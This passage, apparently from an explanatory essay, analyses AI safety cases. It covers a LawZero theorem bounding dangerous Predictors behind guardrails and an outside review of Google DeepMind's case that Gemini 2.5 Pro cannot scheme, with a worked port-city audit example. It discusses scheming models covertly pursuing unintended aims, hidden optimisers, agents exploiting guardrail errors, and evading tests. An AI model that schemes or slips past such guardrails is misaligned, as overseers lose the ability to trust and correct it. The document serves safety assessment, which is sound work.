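νₜ(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up the danger in each band:

νₜ(A) = Σ νₜ(A | B) νₜ(B)
≤ Σ C_bad ν₀(A | B) νₜ(B)
≤ C_bad R_shell Σ νₜ(B) = C_bad R_shell.

The second line uses the definition of C_bad, and the third uses the definition of R_shell and the fact that the band probabilities add up to 1. For example, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous Predictor.

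The theorem therefore ranges over training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Like a factory's defect rate, it gives good reason to trust a machine but doesn't describe what the machine does with each input. Even if every possible training run produced a Predictor that models the chair in detail when given the contract question, the theorem could still hold with a tiny bound, because modelling the chair accurately isn't dangerous in the paper's sense.

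The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and it is useful only if C_bad is also small enough. For readers who reject this assumption, Bengio and colleagues offer the weaker result that, as the Predictor approaches the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result gives no protection before the limit, and it assumes that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. In practice the main theorem needs this too, because if the posterior were dangerous, most Predictors close to it probably would be as well, and R_shell would be near 1.

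In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee more simply, as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. This description makes the guarantee sound easier to establish than it is. A typical random network is harmless because it can't do anything useful, but R_shell also covers random networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained one. Such a network might be very capable, though nobody could find one by drawing random weights. The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare even among these accurate networks.

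### Ten thousand coordinated errors

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Their example is a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose that harming each user takes 100 turns of conversation that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe, which makes 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

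0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the share of Predictors that actually make the whole pattern of errors.

That warning matters because a network uses the same weights for every answer, so its errors can have a common cause. If one misinterpretation caused all 100 errors with a given user, but errors with different users were independent, the share would be 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the guardrail misinterpreted a phrase that the chatbot used with everybody, that could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 1%.

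An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each query. Harm depends on m of these dimensions. If all directions are equally likely, the average share of the squared error in those m dimensions is m/d. With a million queries and m = 10,000, the average is 1%, and the chance of a share of 2% or more is below about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ by the appendix's formula.

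The full bound on the share of dangerous Predictors in a band is

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

Here dΨ measures how rare the harmful pattern is, and is about 1,957 in the example. Three other terms offset it: K accounts for training that happens to concentrate on dangerous Predictors, K_μ for starting weights that favour them, and N for the number of different patterns that would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to grow with m, which is 10,000 here. Corrections totalling only 2,000 would make this bound useless. If a dangerous Predictor had to put half of its squared error in those dimensions, dΨ would be about 800,000, and the same corrections would hardly matter. So the bound depends heavily on how concentrated the harmful errors must be. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet established that for any specific harm, and they concede that the rarity could disappear if harmful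 errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely without much change in its loss.

### What the safety case leaves out

LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes it as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or deployments in which several Predictors interact. It also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer the Predictor towards harm.

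The safety case also doesn't cover adversarial queries. Bengio and colleagues still expect some protection, because the system treats a pasted instruction as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero thinks familiar tricks for getting round a language model's safety training will probably stop working for this reason, but says this needs more study. This defence makes sense against text that tells the Predictor what to do. It doesn't help with the pasted board-member program, because the user only wants the Predictor to work out what the program prints.

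The case doesn't cover agentic systems built on the Predictor either. Suppose the ferry operator has software that drafts offers, queries the Predictor for the one the chair is most likely to accept, and sends that one. Each answer might be honest and pass the guardrail, but the combined system would need its own safety case. The system might also call up a detailed model of the chair for every draft.

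The paper also doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report its beliefs, including those it never puts into words. Bengio and colleagues say that deductions hidden inside the network don't violate epistemic caution as they define it. A Predictor could therefore pass a test of caution on the contract question with a D(q) of 14.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training the Predictor from scratch, and that fine-tuning an existing language model would lose them. If the supplier fine-tuned an existing model, the city can't rely on the theorem. Bengio also expected that an early version might be useful, although the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it.

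Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to model planning and deception, and they say that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without itself being one. They don't promise a Predictor free of detailed agents, so it is a misuse of the theorem to cite it as evidence that a system contains none.

### Whether one trigger query could do harm

The paper considers harms that require many errors or very large ones, so a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause them. One trigger query could still cause a smaller harm. Suppose someone asks whether the operator will withdraw unless the city pays more by Friday, and the Predictor models the operator's AI negotiator in detail. If that model somehow pushed the forecast from 0.2 to 0.9, the city might pay.

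This would take one error in the forecast and perhaps another in the guardrail. If each error has a 1% chance, as in the chatbot example, and the errors are independent, this would happen in one Predictor in 100 if one error is enough, or one in 10,000 if it takes two. The theorem would still hold if the designers chose this as the harmful event, but R_shell might be too large for the bound to be reassuring.

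The theorem is even less useful if the harm is the simulation itself. The Scaffold decides whether to release the answer only after the Predictor has modelled the chair, so the release makes almost no difference to whether the simulation took place. Every Predictor would therefore count as safe on the paper's measure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is vacuous for events that the system's outputs can't influence.

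To address the worry about hidden agents, they rely on the Explainer's traces, which are lists of unobserved statements that the system can return with its answer. They argue that if the Predictor can put an agentic explanation into words, that explanation should appear in the traces, where auditors can read it. A posterior that gave substantial probability to a malicious agent would also give a high probability to the harm that agent might do, making the guardrail more cautious. A false but innocent explanation would have to stay consistent with the Predictor's other probabilities, and training penalises inconsistency. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect explicit reasoning to make goals harder to hide.

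This is a good answer when the detail passes through the Explainer. For the contract question, the traces may give auditors a list of the chair's beliefs to test. But the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then there is no trace. The traces are also only samples, so if the Explainer proposes an agentic explanation 1% of the time, ten traces will include none about 90% of the time.

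Bengio and colleagues also address goals that never surface in words. They argue that a hidden optimiser inside the network could be dangerous only by appearing in the explanations or making many coordinated errors, and the theorem is meant to show that such errors are rare. That is a reasonable reply for the large harms they have in mind. It doesn't cover a detailed model of the chair that improves the forecast, because such a model needn't appear in words or cause any errors.

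### Testing the assumptions

Bengio and colleagues suggest that other researchers try to refute their claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors from different random starting points, then searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many in one band would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't certify it, because that would require either an argument about the network's structure or a reliable way of sampling from the band.

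Testing falls far short of certification. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 clean training runs would show only that at most 0.3% of runs produce a dangerous Predictor, even with a perfect test for danger. Training a large model 1,000 times would also be extremely expensive.

They propose a separate check on whether training favours dangerous Predictors. Among Predictors within a loss band, researchers could test whether anything that affects training, such as the gradients, predicts which ones are dangerous, using some stand-in for real danger. A strong relationship would suggest that C_bad may be large. Finding none would support the assumption, but only for that stand-in.

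### Outside criticism

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice. In the interview, Wiblin raised the objection that such predictors are too easy to turn into agents by asking them which action to take.

Bengio accepts this and wants to build an agent in much the same way. An agent trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio calls a completely adversarial contest between the two "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keeping the agent away from actions whose harm the guardrail is unsure about. This may be a good plan, but the published theorem covers only the Predictor.

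Other critics think the paper draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. A network that grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its top-rated move, even though its weights haven't changed. A fair reply is that how training selects the answers still matters. An agent that wanted the contract approved might change its forecasts if the city stopped following them, whereas an honest predictor would change a forecast only if the facts had changed. This difference supports LawZero's claim about hidden goals, but the safety of the whole system still depends on how people use the answers, which the theorem doesn't address.

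Another criticism is that a predictor can't learn what causes what from records alone. The minutes may show that the treasurer usually votes with the chair without revealing whether the chair persuades the treasurer or both respond to the operator. Bengio replies that the data can include records of what many agents did and what happened next. This helps when somebody has effectively run the experiment. Otherwise, an honest Predictor should remain uncertain, and the accuracy guarantee covers no more than that.

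The criticism most relevant to detailed agents concerns C_bad. Being able to plan helps a network predict people who plan, so training may favour networks with general planning machinery. Dangerous Predictors may be much more common among these networks than among random networks with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so any tendency to favour dangerous ones would have to be accidental. This does remove the most obvious route to danger, but an accidental correlation can still be strong. A Predictor that can work through a dishonest bidder's plan in detail may already have much of the machinery it would need to deceive the guardrail. The theorem allows for this through C_bad, but nobody knows how large that term is.

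## Writing the claim and judging someone else's

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. LawZero took the term from older industries. It dates from 1965, when the British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally. The city could write a safety case to support a claim about detailed agents, and a buyer can judge a supplier's claim by the same standards.

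### What a safety case contains

A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the two, and a record of remaining doubts. The city's claim might be that at most 375 queries a day are trigger queries, and its evidence might be the 10,000 clean queries. The argument is that the auditors drew those queries at random, that their detector catches about 80% of trigger queries, and that people will keep asking similar questions. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt the argument a defeater. A sudden public interest in the board's votes would be one. The city can respond by gathering more evidence, changing the system, or narrowing the claim. If some risk remains, a named person has to decide whether to accept it.

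In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. They criticise one published template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

Feakins and colleagues also object that most AI safety cases begin when the system is finished and rest on testers having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step of many. They want a safety case to start with development and continue until the system is retired.

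That is good advice, but the development record may count against the city. If the supplier trained the predictor on decades of board minutes because this improved its forecasts of votes, that is a reason to expect refinement, and an honest safety case would include it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects". An auditor whose job is to argue that there are no detailed agents does have a reason to stop looking after one clean sample. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. They call a document that merely confirms what its writers wanted "paper safety", a term from the 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. They are right about good practice, but a company can write a document in the format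 of a safety case without gathering evidence this way, and outside reviewers can help detect that.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

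*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this case from outside, each working about one day a week for three months. Their method came from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which asks the people assessing a system to record each defeater and how they dealt with it. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The group then modelled the system, listed ways it could cause harm, looked for counterexamples and rated the evidence. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for confirmation.

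Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the claim itself. In the case's main diagram, the claim is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, with X and Y left as placeholders. In the summary, it is only that the models are "almost certainly incapable" of causing it. The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition: a loss of over $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with its 185,000 employees.

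It was also unclear what counted as the system. Google DeepMind had mainly tested the language model, but the reviewers' own description of the system had eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls and the people who approve its actions. A model that knows little about its situation could learn more from its memory or from a document. The city has the same problem if its auditors test the predictor without the board minutes that the live version can look up.

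Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. The thousand ferry questions had the same weakness. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show these behaviours in these tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities it would need to do harm once in use.

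One of their counterexamples is less convincing. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers, even though nobody had hidden anything. This refutes the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but because it was an accident, it is weak evidence about how much stealth a scheming model would need.

The reviewers also argue that testing a system from the outside can never be enough when failure would be very serious. Engineers of such systems typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing this for the city would take 3 billion clean queries, or more than eight years of its traffic.

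They may have been harsh, because they judged the document as the basis for a decision to release a model without knowing whether Google DeepMind had used it that way. They also saw only what the company had published, and praised the case for being unusually explicit about its argument. Still, naming the model and defining the harm would have taken Google DeepMind very little effort.

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, and how they chose their thresholds. Developers should also identify the weakest parts of the argument, the evidence that would overturn it, and the changes that would make it invalid. Reviewers should receive logs and examples of failures and, where possible, be able to run the tests themselves. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists and explain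 its role in the argument.

### What a claim of no detailed agents must state

For the port city, these requests can become seven entries. Suppose the city also introduces an admission rule that checks each query and blocks some before the predictor runs. The details below are invented.

| The claim must state | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| The exact system | Version 3 of the weights, with the Explainer, the Scaffold and access to board minutes, using at most 20,000 tokens of reasoning per query |
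| The measure and threshold | D(q), found by altering twenty items for each agent, with τ = 12; composite people count |
| The query family | Every free-text query that the admission rule accepts, including the internal queries it leads to |
| The distribution or adversary | November's logs, with trigger queries becoming at most ten times as common; nobody is deliberately looking for them |
| The period and volume of use | 1 January to 31 March, with up to a million queries a day |
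| The confidence | 85%, if the stated assumptions hold |
| The changes that void the claim | New weights, a higher reasoning limit, document uploads, or contract questions exceeding one query in 1,000 |

The city may struggle to fill in the first row if it buys its predictor from a supplier. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model alone, which they could build into a case for their own system, but report that the leading developers don't currently provide one. At a minimum, the city's contract should require the supplier to announce every change to the weights.

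The fourth row would be different for a worst-case claim, because the city would have to say what an adversary can do, such as how many queries they can try and whether they can paste in programs.

The last row needs measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover "immediate successors" of the model for four months, but it gave no measurable limits. The reviewers objected that the company would be trying during that time to improve some of the abilities that the case said were missing. The city's supplier will likewise try to improve its forecasts of votes. An update that makes the forecasts more accurate is also more likely to produce detailed agents, so improved accuracy should prompt a new audit.

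The city also has to monitor contract questions separately from the wider group of questions that depend on a few people's decisions. The wider group makes up 1% of its traffic, and contract questions make up one query in 10,000. If contract questions became fifty times as common, as they did when the board considered closing a ferry terminal, the wider group would grow only from 1% to about 1.5%. Someone watching only the wider group might think that little had changed, even though contract questions had exceeded the tenfold increase that the claim allows for.

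### Working out the city's limit

The clean sample allowed up to 375 trigger queries a day. If trigger queries become ten times as common, the limit rises to 3,750. If the admission rule then stops 99% of them, the number that could reach the predictor is at most

375 × 10 × (1 − 0.99) = 37.5,

or about 38 a day.

The auditors can't get the 99% from the clean sample, because they found no trigger queries in it. They have to test the rule on constructed trigger queries, as they did with the detector. To show with 95% confidence that the rule stops at least 99% of such queries, they would need to try 299 and see it stop them all, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If they tried twenty and the rule stopped them all, they could claim only 86%, and the limit would be about 520 a day.

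Even a perfect result on 299 constructed queries may not carry over to natural ones. Auditors writing trigger queries will probably mention the board, a vote or a contract, and the rule may have learned to detect those words. A resident might instead ask when the dredging at berth 4 will begin. If the rule stops only 90% of natural trigger queries, the limit is 375 a day, the same figure the calculation started with.

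The rule and the detector may also miss the same queries. The limit of 375 includes up to 75 trigger queries a day that the detector would miss, and the tenfold shift raises that number to 750. If these queries are unusual enough to get past the rule too, far more than 38 will reach the predictor. The auditors could test the rule on planted cases that the detector missed, but they have only four of those.

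A more direct method is to sample the queries that the rule accepts. If 100,000 of these were clean, the limit would be about 38 a day, and the calculation would not need the 99% figure. That limit would cover only the present mix of queries. To allow for a tenfold shift, the auditors would need a million clean queries and would have to run the slower test on about 20,000 false alarms. If the city has the resources, it should do this, because it replaces the most doubtful number in the calculation with a measurement of natural queries.

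### How much confidence the result deserves

The final limit of 38 a day also depends on the detector's sensitivity really being 80%. With the more cautious figure of 60%, the starting limit is 500 a day and the final limit is 50.

That result depends on three measurements, each with a 5% chance of being misleading. They are the clean sample, the test of the detector and the test of the admission rule. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe a cautious way to combine such doubts, which is to add them up:

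confidence ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85.

This works even if the doubts are related. If they were independent, the city could multiply the three 0.95s together and get 0.857, which is hardly any better.

Doubts about the components of a claim add up, so each component needs more confidence than the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could reach that level when the components depend on judgements about the future.

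The city's 85% confidence doesn't account for the chance that two judgements of this kind are wrong. One is that trigger queries will become no more than ten times as common, and the other is that natural trigger queries resemble constructed ones. A reader who gives each a 10% chance of being wrong should have only about 65% confidence in the limit. The city has no data to calculate these chances from, so it should state both judgements as assumptions and let readers decide how far to trust them.

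### Three ways to word the claim

A developer can make a strong claim with low confidence or a weaker numerical claim with higher confidence. The city's evidence could lead to three different statements.

The weak wording only reports the test:

> In a random sample of 10,000 queries from November's logs, we found none with a detail score of 12 or more. Our detector caught 16 of 20 planted cases.

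The evidence fully supports this. It is useful to another auditor, but it doesn't tell the city what to expect in January.

The middle wording makes a prediction:

> From 1 January to 31 March, an average of no more than 50 queries a day will reach a detail score of 12 in the system described, provided it receives no more than a million queries a day. We are 85% confident in this limit if trigger queries become no more than ten times as common as they were in November and the admission rule stops natural trigger queries as often as constructed ones.

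The evidence supports this claim if the rule stopped all 299 constructed queries and readers accept both assumptions. The city should attach the table of seven entries and tell whoever approves the system that 50 a day could add up to 4,500 over the three months. That total may be acceptable if the worry is an occasional distorted forecast, but not if each detailed agent might be a person.

The strong wording is the one the city wanted at the beginning:

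> This system contains no detailed agents.

The evidence does not support the claim. A limit of 50 a day would allow a detailed model of the chair every half hour, and the wording leaves unclear which queries it covers. LawZero's theorem doesn't support the claim either, because it limits harm, not what the Predictor computes.

The city can still make a strong claim about its web form if the auditors have run every query the form allows and found them all clean.

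### Judging somebody else's claim

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that it is becoming less safe to assume that whoever wrote a good safety case understood the system, because developers are under pressure to work quickly and AI can write a coherent case that nobody involved understands. They propose that the decision-maker should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, the official who signs the city's claim should be able to work out that the limit doubles to 100 a day if the admission rule stops 98% of trigger queries instead of 99%. The researchers have designed tests of this kind but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

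Having more than one reader also helps. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two people look for faulty reasoning in a safety case about the vertical distance between aircraft. One found 15 faults and the other 18, but only four were the same, partly because one of them stopped marking a fault that kept recurring.

Greenwell and colleagues list 33 fallacies, several of which an auditor of the predictor could easily commit. Examples include using an unrepresentative sample and giving a falsely precise number, such as "37.5 trigger queries a day". Another is arguing from ignorance, or treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for a sufficiently exhaustive search that found nothing. Planted cases help show whether a search meets that standard.

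| Faulty claim | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| "No agents were found." | In answer to which queries? |
| "There is no agent in the weights." | What does the system build when a query supplies the details? |
| "It passed a thousand tests." | How many of them depended on what a particular person believes? |
| "Our detector raised no alarms." | How many planted cases did it catch? |
| "99.99% of queries are clean." | How many queries a day are in the other 0.01%? |
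| "The filter stops 99% of trigger queries." | Were they natural queries, or did the testers write them? |
| "Experts tried to trigger one and failed." | How long did they try, and did they find the ones you had planted? |
| "The system passed its audit." | What has changed since then? |
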